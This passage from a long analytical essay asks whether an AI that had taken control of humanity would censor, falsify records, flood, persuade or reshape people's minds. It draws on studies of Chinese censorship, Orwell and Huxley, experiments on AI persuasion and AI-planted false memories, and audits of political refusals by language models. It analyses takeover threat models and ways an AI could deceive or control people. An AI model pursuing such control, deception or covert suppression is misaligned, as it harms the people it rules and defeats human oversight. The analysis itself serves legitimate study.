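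Mourning can work in the same way. The Beijing protests of 1989 began when students gathered to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist former leader of the Party. In November 2022, people in Shanghai held a vigil on a street named after the city of Urumqi for the victims of a fire in that city. Many blamed the deaths on the government's pandemic restrictions. Protesters in Shanghai and elsewhere held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor but whose meaning everyone present understood.

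Chinese censors seem to consider whether a commemoration could draw people in mainland China into the streets. Hong Kong used to have a large protest march every 1 July, the anniversary of its return from Britain to China. Few mainland readers were likely to join the 2013 march, and when King and colleagues submitted posts about it to mainland sites, censors were not clearly more likely to remove them than posts about ordinary news.

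An AI custodian could leave the history in its books and remove only the dates and places. Or it could keep the dates and rely on having too many anniversaries for any one to stand out. If its libraries described 10,000 revolts, each day would be the anniversary of about 27 of them on average. Removing most of these histories could backfire by making the remaining dates more conspicuous.

In open custody, the date of the takeover would probably stand out, and people could remember it without a library. If they wrongly believed that the custodian had rescued humanity, the custodian might make that day a public holiday. But its opponents could also use the holiday to meet each other, as the students did in Prague.

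### Whether an AI would need to fear a crowd

An AI that could watch every gathering might stop a revolt at the gathering itself and ignore what people had read beforehand. It might not even have to ban gatherings, because crowds would no longer protect the people in them. If a hundred police officers can each arrest one person, they can arrest everyone in a crowd of 100 but only 1% of a crowd of 10,000. A custodian with a drone for every person could restrain everyone in either crowd. Ben would then be no safer with Carla beside him. If he was waiting only for safety, he would never join, and only people like Ana would protest.

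Some people might still join the crowd for other reasons, such as the camaraderie and sense of importance that Kuran mentions. Both would grow with the crowd however many drones were watching, so a mature custodian could face a very large protest. But the protesters would have no human soldiers to win over and no economy to shut down, so the custodian could let them continue.

It would also be harder to surprise than the Shah was. Kuran told Persuasion that revolts surprise us because people can hide what they want, which they could not do if their preferences were written on their foreheads. An AI that had listened to the same people for decades might be able to guess most of their preferences. It might notice that a protest depended on Ben and try to change his mind, without removing a book or breaking up a meeting. It would have to keep doing this, though, since someone else might act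 on impulse.

The people most able to harm a custodian would not need a crowd. Five engineers who wanted to build a rival AI could make their plan common knowledge among themselves by meeting, so banning rallies and commemorations would not stop them. Banning private friendships might, but the custodian would probably learn more by letting the engineers meet and listening to them. If it suspected gaps in its surveillance, it could keep potential conspirators apart as a precaution, but this would intrude on ordinary life far more than closing a library would.

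A custodian that still depended on human workers would have more to fear from a crowd, because the workers could hurt it by walking out together. They might have read Locke for years without causing trouble, but a memorial service for colleagues who had died in the takeover would give the custodian more reason to worry, because the workers could all see how many of them were angry.

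## Rewriting, distraction and persuasion in place of bans

A custodian could suppress a book it disliked without banning it. It could make the book tedious to get, surround it with thousands of others, change what it says, or talk readers out of agreeing with it. Most of these methods would remove no books, so a full library would not prove that people in custody were free to think.

### Fear, friction and flooding

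The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who worked with King and Pan on their studies of deleted posts, sorts censorship into three methods. New Books Network's page on *Censored*, her book about the Chinese internet, summarises them. Fear means threatening people with punishment for reading or sharing something. Friction means making the material slower or more expensive to reach. Flooding means publishing other material to distract or confuse people. Fear works only if people know what they must avoid, but Roberts told Farrell in the interview *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding send people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious.

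The Chinese government uses all three. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts says the government reorders search results so that some never appear, and aims fear particularly at journalists and well-known social media users. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the government flood social media with about 448 million posts a year, most of which cheerfully change the subject instead of answering critics.

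In *Censored*, Roberts compares friction to a tax on information. Anyone willing to spend the time or money can get round it, and she thinks this suits the government better than a perfect barrier would. Suppose a thousand people would read a history of the Haitian Revolution if it were available near their homes. Perhaps fifty would travel for a day to read it, and two would keep looking for a year. Friction would stop nearly everyone who might have joined a crowd, but not the two most determined readers.

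A few patient people would threaten a mature custodian more than a crowd would, so friction would protect it less well than it protects a human government. It could still learn how much people cared from the effort they made to keep looking. Friction also fails in a crisis, when a ruler most needs it. People then become willing to search for hidden information, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

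Two further methods, falsification and persuasion, can be used even when readers have access to the record. Falsification changes the record itself, while persuasion tries to change what people conclude from it without altering it.

| Method | What the custodian does about a history of the Haitian Revolution | What a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | It punishes people who lend the book | The punishments |
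| Friction | It keeps one paper copy in a distant library | A badly run library |
| Flooding | It adds ten thousand other histories, most of them dull | Too much choice |
| Falsification | It changes the ending so that the rebels lose | Nothing, unless she has an older copy |
| Persuasion | It provides a tutor who argues that the revolt did more harm than good | An argument that she can try to answer |

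Deliberately flooding people with entertainment to distract them is hard to tell apart from generosity. If a custodian made wonderful films and games for everyone, people might stop reading Locke without anyone intending it. That would not count as suppression, which has to be deliberate, but Locke would have as few readers as if it were.

### What Orwell's and Huxley's rulers do with books

The critic Neil Postman wrote that George Orwell feared people who would ban books, while Aldous Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. The contrast doesn't fit *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or *Brave New World* very well.

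In Orwell's *1984*, the Party rewrites more than it bans. Winston Smith works at the Ministry of Truth, where he alters old newspapers so that the Party's predictions always appear correct, and a furnace destroys the originals. When the Party cuts the chocolate ration to twenty grammes a week, people demonstrate the next day to thank the Party for raising the ration to twenty.

The Party's difficulty is that it needs people like Winston, who have to see the truth to remove it. He once held a newspaper photograph proving that three men had confessed to crimes they could not have committed, but destroyed it out of fear. The Party trains its members in "doublethink", the ability to accept two contradictory beliefs at once. An AI custodian could do the rewriting itself, so no human would see both versions. It could also keep an accurate copy for its own use, so it would not have to deceive itself.

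The Party also makes no attempt to teach its ideology to the "proles", who are about 85% of the population. It supplies them with films, football, beer and machine-written novels, and its agents pick out the few who might become dangerous. It reserves heavy indoctrination for Party members, whose work keeps it in power. Hume made the same distinction between a tyrant's subjects and his guards. If a custodian's guards were machines, it might regard all humans the way the Party regards proles.

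In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government grows babies in bottles and teaches them slogans while they sleep. Nurses give lower-caste infants electric shocks when they crawl towards books. Adults take a drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. Yet Mustapha Mond, who rules Western Europe, also bans old books. He keeps the Bible in a safe and forbids Shakespeare, mainly because the plays are old and beautiful and he wants people to like new things.

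Mond restricts science too. He was a gifted physicist until his superiors made him choose between exile and a career in government. In the novel's later chapters, he reads a biology paper that he considers masterly and forbids its publication. He does so because its ideas might lead clever readers to doubt that happiness is the highest good, not because of anything they could build from it.

Mond seems to need these bans because the World State needs some intelligent people to run it, and their conditioning sometimes fails. He sends the failures to islands, where they can think as they like in interesting company. Hardly anyone in his world could follow the plays. Even Helmholtz Watson, a talented writer, bursts out laughing at Juliet's appeal to her mother when he hears *Romeo and Juliet*, because people grown in bottles find mothers obscene.

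Orwell and Huxley both imagined rulers who depended on educated humans and controlled them more tightly than everyone else. An AI custodian that didn't need educated humans would lack that reason to rewrite newspapers or lock up the Bible. If it saw them as possible inventors of a rival AI, it might exile them to islands instead, as Mond does in Huxley's novel, provided that it could watch them there.

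### Students who could read what they liked

Researchers can test whether people would read forbidden material if they could. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. Some already used software that gets around the government's block on foreign websites. The researchers gave a random two thirds of the others free use of such software for 18 months.

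They also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites. Over another two months they ran four rounds of quizzes that students could answer by looking at the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for a correct answer.

Free access alone did very little. Only 55% of students given the software without encouragement activated it, while 86% of students who won a video-streaming account at the same time activated that within a week. Students with access alone spent almost no time on foreign news. Telling students about the news sites also made little difference, but the quizzes did. After the payments stopped, the encouraged group still spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than students with access alone. At the end, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to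 keep the software.

Reading foreign news for a few minutes a week was associated with large changes of opinion. These students trusted the central government about 21% less than students who had not been reading it, and they expected the Chinese economy to grow more slowly. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21% among the rest. But they were no more likely to report taking part in protests. People in an AI's custody could not move abroad, so it is hard to say how they would act on the same discontent.

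Fear does not seem to have kept the students from foreign news. They knew that the software logged the sites they visited, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. The logs identified them by number, not name, which may have reassured them. Still, their behaviour somewhat supports the idea that people living under a custodian's drones would come to ignore the drones.

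The students also told one another little about the news. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, each roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. A student with three roommates would therefore inform about 0.4 people on average. News soon stops spreading when each person who knows it informs fewer than one other, though the students may have told friends whom the researchers did not observe.

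Chen and Yang conclude that the censorship works partly because people don't ask for what it hides. Yang told the American Economic Association that opponents of censorship therefore have to tell people where to look. A custodian could use the same finding to suppress a history without banning it, by leaving the book in the library and making sure nobody recommended it. But a prize worth the price of a coffee was enough to change these students' habits, so the custodian would have to control teachers, reviewers and enthusiastic friends, which might be more work than removing the book.

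These were students at elite universities, and most could already find some criticism of the government. People who had grown up with no other source of news might show even less interest, or be more shocked by what they found.

### A new politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new school politics course, province by province, and said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. Students in the same province who started high school one year apart could study entirely different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had studied the old course with those who had studied the new one, allowing for differences between provinces and year groups.

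The new course moved many opinions in the direction the government wanted. Students who had taken it trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These effects were about 10–20% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group that took the old course to between its 54th and 58th percentiles. The change was still visible years later, among students with a reputation for being unusually critical of the government.

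The course failed to achieve other aims. It had no clear effect on national identity, and students' support for environmental protection fell slightly instead of rising. Political behaviour, such as voting or joining political groups, did not change significantly, although students had few chances to do either.

Cantoni and colleagues also estimated a persuasion rate, the share of people without a given opinion who adopt it because of what they read or hear. The median across all the opinions and behaviour they studied was 8%. Using a similar measure, Chen and Yang found a median of about 45% for students who read uncensored news. The two studies addressed different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that if a ruler relied on textbooks while letting people read its critics, the critics would often be more persuasive.

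Small changes in average opinion could still matter to a custodian that feared only a few extremists. Suppose that hostility to it follows a bell curve, and that only people at least three standard deviations more hostile than average, about one in 740, would attempt a revolt. If schooling made everyone 0.2 standard deviations less hostile, the figure would fall to about one in 1,460. Making such people ten times rarer would take a shift of 0.64 standard deviations, more than three times the upper end of the range in the Chinese study.

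This calculation assumes that the most hostile people respond to a textbook as much as everyone else does. Someone whose family died in the takeover might not respond at all.

### What AI systems leave out today

Some AI systems already withhold history and political opinions from their users. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that prompted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to comment in Mandarin on 646 politically sensitive topics. One kind of censorship it recorded was the error message "Content Exists Risk" in place of an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a complete refusal "hard" censorship and an evasive answer "soft" censorship. It reports that R1's restrictions persist in several languages and pass to models trained to imitate it.

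Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested which kinds of political request ten models would refuse. The researchers kept each request the same but changed the setting from China to a foreign democracy or an imaginary place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. These models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Human censors had treated posts about collective action in much the same way.

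The models were cruder than those censors in that they also refused some criticism that had little to do with organising, although they could distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make models refuse too much because they could get into trouble for leaving forbidden content available. The researchers can't tell how far Chinese law, the training data or the developers' own choices caused the pattern.

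Not every model behaves this way. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, including the claim that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten of them complied almost as often as on other political topics, with a drop of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied more often on the claims about China (83%) than on harmless political ones (70%).

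Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods, which developers use to make AI systems follow human intentions, also give censors a set of tools. The methods work at three stages:

- Before training, developers can filter the text that a model learns from. A model that never reads about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later. This is the most expensive method and goes deepest.
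- After the main training, developers can reward some answers and discourage others. China's regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.
- When the model is running, developers can give it hidden instructions or put a filter on its answers. Journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

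The quick methods can go wrong. Elon Musk publicly promised to correct answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model. Later changes to its hidden instructions included one to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok then praised Hitler. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because they think powerful AI would be dangerous without it. They also consider the objection that a government can simply ban foreign models.

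Censorship through an assistant would be harder to detect than the removal of books from a library. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can count deleted posts, but only the person who asked a question sees the refusal. If people in custody relied on AI assistants to find books, translate old languages and draft letters, the custodian could hide a subject by making the assistants slightly unhelpful about it. It could even help some readers less than others, though friends who compared their results might notice.

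In all these examples, people decided what the AI should leave out, or their censorship shaped the text it learned from. The examples are good evidence that an AI can censor selectively in many separate conversations, but they don't indicate what an AI that no one controlled would choose to hide.

### An AI that argues with everyone

A custodian might prefer to argue against Locke's ideas instead of hiding them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans. In their first study, people in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less.

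The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

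The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying information quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching alone had not improved the debaters' results by a statistically significant amount.

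A custodian could talk to every person for years, with no rival AI to argue back. It could also falsify the sources people used to check its claims, which would make its persuasion much more powerful. But the people in these experiments had no particular reason to distrust the AI. Someone who knew that her tutor worked for the system that had seized power might dismiss a good argument because of its source. The experiments also measured political ratings just after a short conversation, which doesn't show that an AI could create lifelong loyalty.

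Researchers told these AIs to persuade people, so the results are evidence that they can do it but not that they want to. A custodian with the same ability might use it to calm a rioter or teach chemistry, or might not use it.

### Changing what people remember

An AI can also affect what people think they saw. In a 2024 experiment led by Samantha Chan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then discussed it with a chatbot built on a large language model, which asked them questions that included five misleading ones. They formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no such interview, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a written questionnaire. The false memories were just as common a week later.

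Pictures can do this too. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed another 200 people a set of photographs. Some participants later saw short videos made from AI-altered versions of the photographs, and they reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again.

An older Italian study deals more directly with political history. Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus (2007) showed people either real or doctored photographs of two protests. They added crowds of onlookers to the Tank Man picture, and people who saw that version remembered more people at the protest. They added police in riot gear and a masked demonstrator to a picture of a peaceful demonstration in Rome. People who saw that version remembered the event as more violent and said they were less willing to join a protest in future.

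These experiments altered details of a video, a set of photographs or distant news events. It would be far harder to persuade a man who had watched a drone kill his brother that the brother had died of natural causes. A custodian would find it easier to mislead people about events they knew only from pictures, which after a century or two would include the whole takeover. Here too, researchers chose the false details, so the results aren't evidence of whether an AI would want to plant any.

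### Minds that approve of the custodian

An AI custodian with advanced neuroscience might change people's minds directly, so that everyone approved of its rule. Greenblatt counts this as equivalent to death. If an AI replaced someone's values with its own preferences, the person who held the old values would be gone, even if her body was healthy.

But some changes are much smaller. Suppose a woman wakes up with the same memories, tastes and love for her children, but no longer objects to the custodian. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuing connection between a person's memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. On his view, she has mostly survived. People also change their politics without dying, but they usually do so for reasons they can examine, and she was given no reason for her change.

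Children are a harder case for Greenblatt's rule. A custodian could leave every adult alone and shape each new baby to approve of it, as Huxley's nurses do. No child would lose values she already had, so it is less clear that anyone would have died. Yet within about a century, almost everyone alive would approve of the custodian.

Approval of this kind would not make the custodian's rule legitimate. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, argued that people's acceptance of a ruler does not count in the ruler's favour if the ruler's own power produced it. His principle covers schools and propaganda as well as brain surgery, so in ordinary politics it applies to varying degrees. It would clearly apply in the extreme case, because the custodian would have determined both what people were asked and how they answered.

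Whether the custodian would still need censorship depends on how it had changed people. It might have changed them so that they could read Locke but would always conclude that his argument did not apply to the custodian. Their reasoning would have to fail on this subject, and a good enough book might expose the mistake. The custodian might therefore withhold such books as a precaution, just as Mond bans books in *Brave New World* even though almost everyone has been conditioned.

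Another kind of rewriting would change only what people wanted. A woman might read Locke, agree that the custodian was a usurper, and not mind. The custodian could let her write honest political philosophy and teach an accurate history of the takeover, because no argument would make her want to act against it. If everyone were like her, it could let people read anything.

Her own diary might cause the custodian more trouble than Locke's books. If she had hated the custodian before it changed her, she could read pages of anger in her own handwriting and wonder what had happened to her. If the change was thorough, she might feel about those pages as a religious convert does about the years before his conversion, and put the diary away. If the change was incomplete, the custodian would have to alter the diary or change her again.

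Even then, the custodian might have to keep its ban on dangerous tools. Someone who approved of the custodian would probably obey its rule against building another AI, but if the custody were hidden, she would not know about the rule.

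## Reasons a custodian might leave thought free

An AI custodian that could censor, falsify or persuade with almost no effort might still leave people's books and arguments alone. It might be too strong to care what they thought, or it might learn something useful from their complaints. It might expect a ban to make an idea more attractive. Or it might be keeping people for a purpose that a censored culture would spoil.

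### Kant's well-disciplined army

Kant published *What Is Enlightenment?* in 1784, when Frederick II ruled Prussia. He wrote that a ruler can tell his subjects to argue as much as they like, about whatever they like, provided they obey. To say this, the ruler must be enlightened, unafraid of imagined threats, and backed by a large, well-disciplined army that can keep the peace. Kant thought a republic would not dare to say the same, and he found it odd that people with less political freedom could have more room to think.

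Kant's "What Is Enlightenment?" explains how someone can argue and obey at once. An officer on duty has to carry out orders without disputing them, but he may later publish an essay on the army's mistakes. A citizen has to pay his taxes but may write that they are unjust. The ruler loses nothing, because the officer still fights and the citizen still pays. Under a mature custodian, humans would have no essential duties, so obeying would mean little more than keeping away from dangerous tools.

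Frederick's army had nearly 200,000 men, but they came from the same society as the people they guarded, and he could have lost his throne if an argument convinced enough of them. Consistent with that risk, he tolerated criticism of religion more than political criticism. Kant admitted that he was thinking mainly of religion. The playwright Gotthold Lessing had complained in 1769 that freedom in Berlin meant publishing as much nonsense against religion as one liked, and that anyone who spoke up for the rights of subjects would soon find out how slavish Prussia was. Political writing would not make an AI custodian's drones desert, so Kant's argument fits the AI better than it fitted Frederick.

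Frederick died in 1786, and his nephew Frederick William II inherited the army. Two years later the new king tightened censorship. In 1794 he reprimanded Kant for writing about religion, and Kant promised to stop. The army was no weaker than before, so its strength alone can't explain Frederick's tolerance. It made tolerance safe for him, but he also had to want it. A custodian would not die and leave its power to a less tolerant heir, but it could change its mind, and nobody could hold it to its earlier policy.

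Kant ended the essay by predicting that people who got used to thinking for themselves would gradually become more able to act freely, and that governments would come to treat them with the dignity they deserved. A cautious ruler could read this as a warning. But however freely people thought, they could change how an AI custodian governed only by persuading it, so Kant's prediction would worry the AI only if it doubted that its values were stable.

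His condition that the ruler must not fear shadows is harder to judge for an AI. A custodian that planned for a billion years and owned several galaxies might reasonably worry about a one-in-a-trillion danger, though the same worry would be absurd in a human king.

### What a ruler learns from critics

Some autocrats let newspapers criticise officials because the rulers can't otherwise find out what those officials are doing. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, by the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler who can learn about his officials from a secret service or from free media. The secret service may collude with the officials it watches, and preventing this is expensive. Free media gather information from many sources and so restrain officials, but they may also help citizens act together against the ruler. A ruler who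 lives on oil money needs good officials less, so the model predicts less press freedom in resource-rich countries. The economists found that data from different countries and over time were consistent with this prediction.

In *China's Strategic Censorship*, Lorentzen (2014) shows how a ruler might get the benefit of a free press without the revolt. His model works roughly like this:

1. The ruler decides how many critical reports to allow, what to pay officials, and how to punish an official whose town appears in a report.
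2. Each official decides whether to steal.
3. Each town does well or badly, depending partly on its official and partly on the state of the whole country.
4. Journalists report on the towns that are doing badly, until they reach the ruler's limit.
5. The ruler punishes the officials in those towns.
6. People in each unhappy town decide whether to revolt, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if more towns join it.

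Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 towns and that a revolt's chance of success equals the percentage of towns that join. People in an unhappy town will join a revolt if they think its chance of success is above 60%. Bad years are five times as common as terrible ones.

| Kind of year | Unhappy towns | Reports from a free press | Reports if the ruler stops them at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
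| Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bad | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Terrible | 80 | 80 | 40 |

With a free press, everyone knows when a terrible year has come, and 80 towns revolt with an 80% chance of success. With the limit, people who read 40 reports can't tell a bad year from a terrible one. They would put the chance of success at about 47% even if every unhappy town joined, so they stay at home. In a terrible year, people in the 40 unhappy towns that the newspapers left out can work out that the censors have intervened. But they know that people in the other 40 unhappy towns can't be sure of this, and they won't revolt without those towns.

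Officials still have a reason to be honest, because one who steals is caught whenever the newspapers report on his town. That happens every time in ordinary and bad years and half the time in terrible ones. The ruler has to pay officials more, because honest ones are sometimes punished for bad luck. When he stops the reports at 40, he also doesn't learn about the other 40 towns.

This arrangement protects complaints about a mayor much better than it protects political philosophy. It depends on journalists keeping to local matters, because unrestricted criticism of national politics would let people in each town learn how people elsewhere felt. The media professionals Shao surveyed distinguished similarly between complaints about public services and challenges to the Party. A ruler who grants a freedom because it is useful can also take it back. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China*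 (2020) describes how Chinese reporters had leeway to cover the economy until the state began to restrict them and even arrested some who reported bad news.

A custodian with cameras everywhere would learn little from journalists. It would resemble an oil-rich ruler whose secret service never took bribes. The models predict that such a ruler would allow less press freedom than others, because a free press can help people overthrow a ruler. But people could not overthrow a mature custodian, so it would risk almost nothing by allowing a free press. It would also gain almost nothing, so the models imply that it would have hardly any reason to allow or suppress one.

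Cameras might not show a custodian everything it wanted to know. People who fear punishment for their opinions hide them, as Kuran argued, so a custodian that punished nobody for talking would probably get a more accurate picture of what people thought. It might also want an independent check on its surveillance systems. If ten of them shared a blind spot, a human who could safely publish what she had seen might be the first to report it.

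Watching people also can't reveal conclusions that nobody has reached yet. If a custodian wanted to know what humans would think about justice after another thousand years of argument, it would have to let them argue or simulate people arguing, and the simulated people would need the same freedom for the answer to be worth having. Perhaps few AIs would want to know this, but one that did would have a reason to protect political philosophy in particular.

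Human autocrats usually use surveillance alongside censorship rather than in place of it. In a research review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2024) concludes that censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression work as integrated systems. Surveillance helps censors identify whom to silence. A custodian that watched everyone could therefore tolerate more dissent, but it could also suppress dissent more easily.

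### When a ban makes people look

In AD 25, two followers of Sejanus, the emperor Tiberius's powerful minister, accused the historian Cremutius Cordus of a new crime: publishing a history that praised Brutus and called Cassius the last of the Romans. Brutus and Cassius had led the murder of Julius Caesar, the founder of the emperor's dynasty, about seventy years earlier. In *The Annals*, Tacitus gives Cordus a defence speech, in which he points out that Livy praised Caesar's enemy Pompey so warmly that the emperor Augustus teased him about it, and they stayed friends. When Cicero praised another of Caesar's enemies, Caesar wrote a reply. Cordus says that people soon forget insults if rulers ignore them, but that an angry response looks like an admission that the insults are true.

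Cordus then starved himself to death. The Senate ordered officials to burn his books, but people hid copies and republished them. Tacitus mocks rulers who imagine that their power today can make later generations forget. He thinks persecution only increases the authority of talented writers.

Cordus's defence is not entirely convincing. Modern readers have found it implausible that an emperor would not mind praise of Brutus and Cassius, and Wisse's *Remembering Cremutius Cordus* offers a new reading of the surrounding text to solve the problem. The survival of the books is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Roman teacher Quintilian, the version that people read later left out the passages that had ruined Cordus. Only a few fragments of the history survive today, though the burning may not be to blame, since most of Livy is also lost and nobody banned him. But Cordus is now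 famous for his trial, not for anything his readers learned about Brutus. And if an earlier emperor had burned every copy of some other history and silenced everyone who had read it, Tacitus could not have written about it.

A better-documented ban backfired in China. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. People could keep using it only through a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block by connecting through a computer abroad. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied posts tagged with a location in mainland China. In their sample, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% carried on. They estimate very roughly that 8 to 16 million people were getting around the block.

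Many of them had not used a VPN before. The app VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the block and the sixth the day it began. These people could have installed a VPN earlier, but the Open Technology Fund points out that they did so only after losing something they were used to.

The VPN also gave people access to other websites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the first accounts these new users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users were. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the killings of 1989, although the Wikipedia figures cover readers in every country.

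Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Tacitus described bans that made the banned thing more popular, whereas Instagram lost almost half its active users in China. Those who stayed had only wanted their photographs, but the tool they used to get them also gave access to everything else that was blocked. Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect when a ban is sudden, people can't easily replace what they have lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading the ban. China restricted Google more slowly, making it work badly from 2010 and blocking it outright only in 2014. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that a crisis can also lead people to get around censorship.

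A custodian that controlled every computer could prevent most of this, since no one could download a VPN. But people could still come across banned political books while looking for other banned things. A woman who visits a smuggler for the next book in a banned detective series may notice a copy of Locke on the same shelf. This gives a custodian a good reason not to ban anything people enjoy every day, but a much weaker reason not to ban Locke, because few people would miss his books enough to visit a smuggler.

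The gateway effect would also fade with time. The generation that lived through the takeover would have the strongest habits and the most copies hidden at home, but their great-grandchildren probably wouldn't miss a book they had never seen. Because sudden and visible bans cause the most trouble, a patient custodian might suppress a book quietly, by letting it go slowly out of print, rather than leave it alone.

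A custodian that suppresses thought quietly risks discovery. If the chance of discovery is one in a thousand each year, the cumulative chance is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. People who learned that the custodian had secretly altered one history would have reason to doubt all the others, including any accurate ones that made the custodian look good. A custodian that banned books openly would not lose its readers' trust in this way.

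If a mature custodian has nothing to fear from people who have read Locke, it has little to fear from people who are angry that they can't. The risk that censorship will backfire matters most to a custodian that still needs human workers, which is also the custodian with the most reason to censor. It would have to choose between the risk that workers might be influenced by what they read and the risk that they might resent a ban.

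### A custodian that cares about people

Besides seeing culture as a possible danger or a source of information, the custodian might value it, depending on why it keeps people alive.

Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a 2025 blog post, argues that even a benevolent superintelligence, which would seem the least likely to censor people, might have to hide a great deal from them. The post draws on the scientist Michael Nielsen's argument that an AI which discovers useful truths will inevitably discover dangerous ones nearby. An AI that wants people to be well will keep a discovery to itself if it expects the discovery to cause mass death, and it may also deceive people to make them less likely to find it on their own.

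Most people think that controlling their own lives is part of living well, so they would resent an AI that openly withheld knowledge. If the AI cared about their resentment, it might trick them into thinking they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. The post concludes that people would end up as well-kept pets.

This AI starts by hiding knowledge of dangerous technology. To keep people convinced that they governed themselves, it would also have to falsify the history of the takeover and much of the news. A custodian that cared about people's feelings, but not about whether their beliefs were true, might therefore suppress more ideas than one that cared about neither.

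Whether a custodian would leave thought free depends largely on what it thinks is good for people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He expected most people to refuse it, because they want to write a novel or make a friend, not just feel as if they have. A custodian that agreed with him would think a falsified history made people's lives worse even if they never noticed, while one that valued only pleasant experiences would see nothing wrong with it.

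People are less sure than Nozick expected that they would choose reality over an experience machine. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in one all along, then asked whether they would like to leave. About half preferred to stay. People who had grown up in hidden custody would be in much the same position, and a custodian that wanted to respect their wishes could not assume they would all want the truth.

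A caring custodian could let each person choose whether to learn about the takeover. People at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, can take a test that shows whether they will develop it, and most have decided not to, though they know they could take it at any time. The custodian could similarly keep a complete archive of the takeover and tell everyone where it was. This would work only if the custodian ruled openly, because the archive's existence would reveal a hidden custodian.

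### A custodian paid to keep people

If an AI spared humans because an alien civilisation might pay for them, the effect on culture would depend on what the buyer wanted. Some buyers would insist on a society that had not been altered. Collectors pay less for an old coin that someone has polished, even though it looks better. An alien historian might likewise value a human society less if its memory of its own past had been cleaned up, and a custodian that expected such a buyer would avoid changing the culture.

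Other buyers might want only a certain number of healthy humans, or might pay out of pity and care mainly that nobody was in pain. The custodian could then censor as it liked. It would also be tempted to provide only what the buyer could check. A visitor could count people and examine their health in an afternoon, but might take years to find out whether their history books were accurate, especially if the custodian was translating. The custodian could offer its archive as proof that nothing was missing, but the buyer couldn't be sure that the custodian hadn't left things out of it.

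Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their own world might reward AIs for being kind. Those humans would presumably dislike seeing other humans lied to, and they could inspect the AI's behavior closely because they would be running the simulation in which it was being tested. An AI that took this possibility seriously would have a reason to let people read freely as well as to keep them alive. But it would have to guess which humans were judging it, and many humans have approved of censorship.

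### A custodian that wants a record

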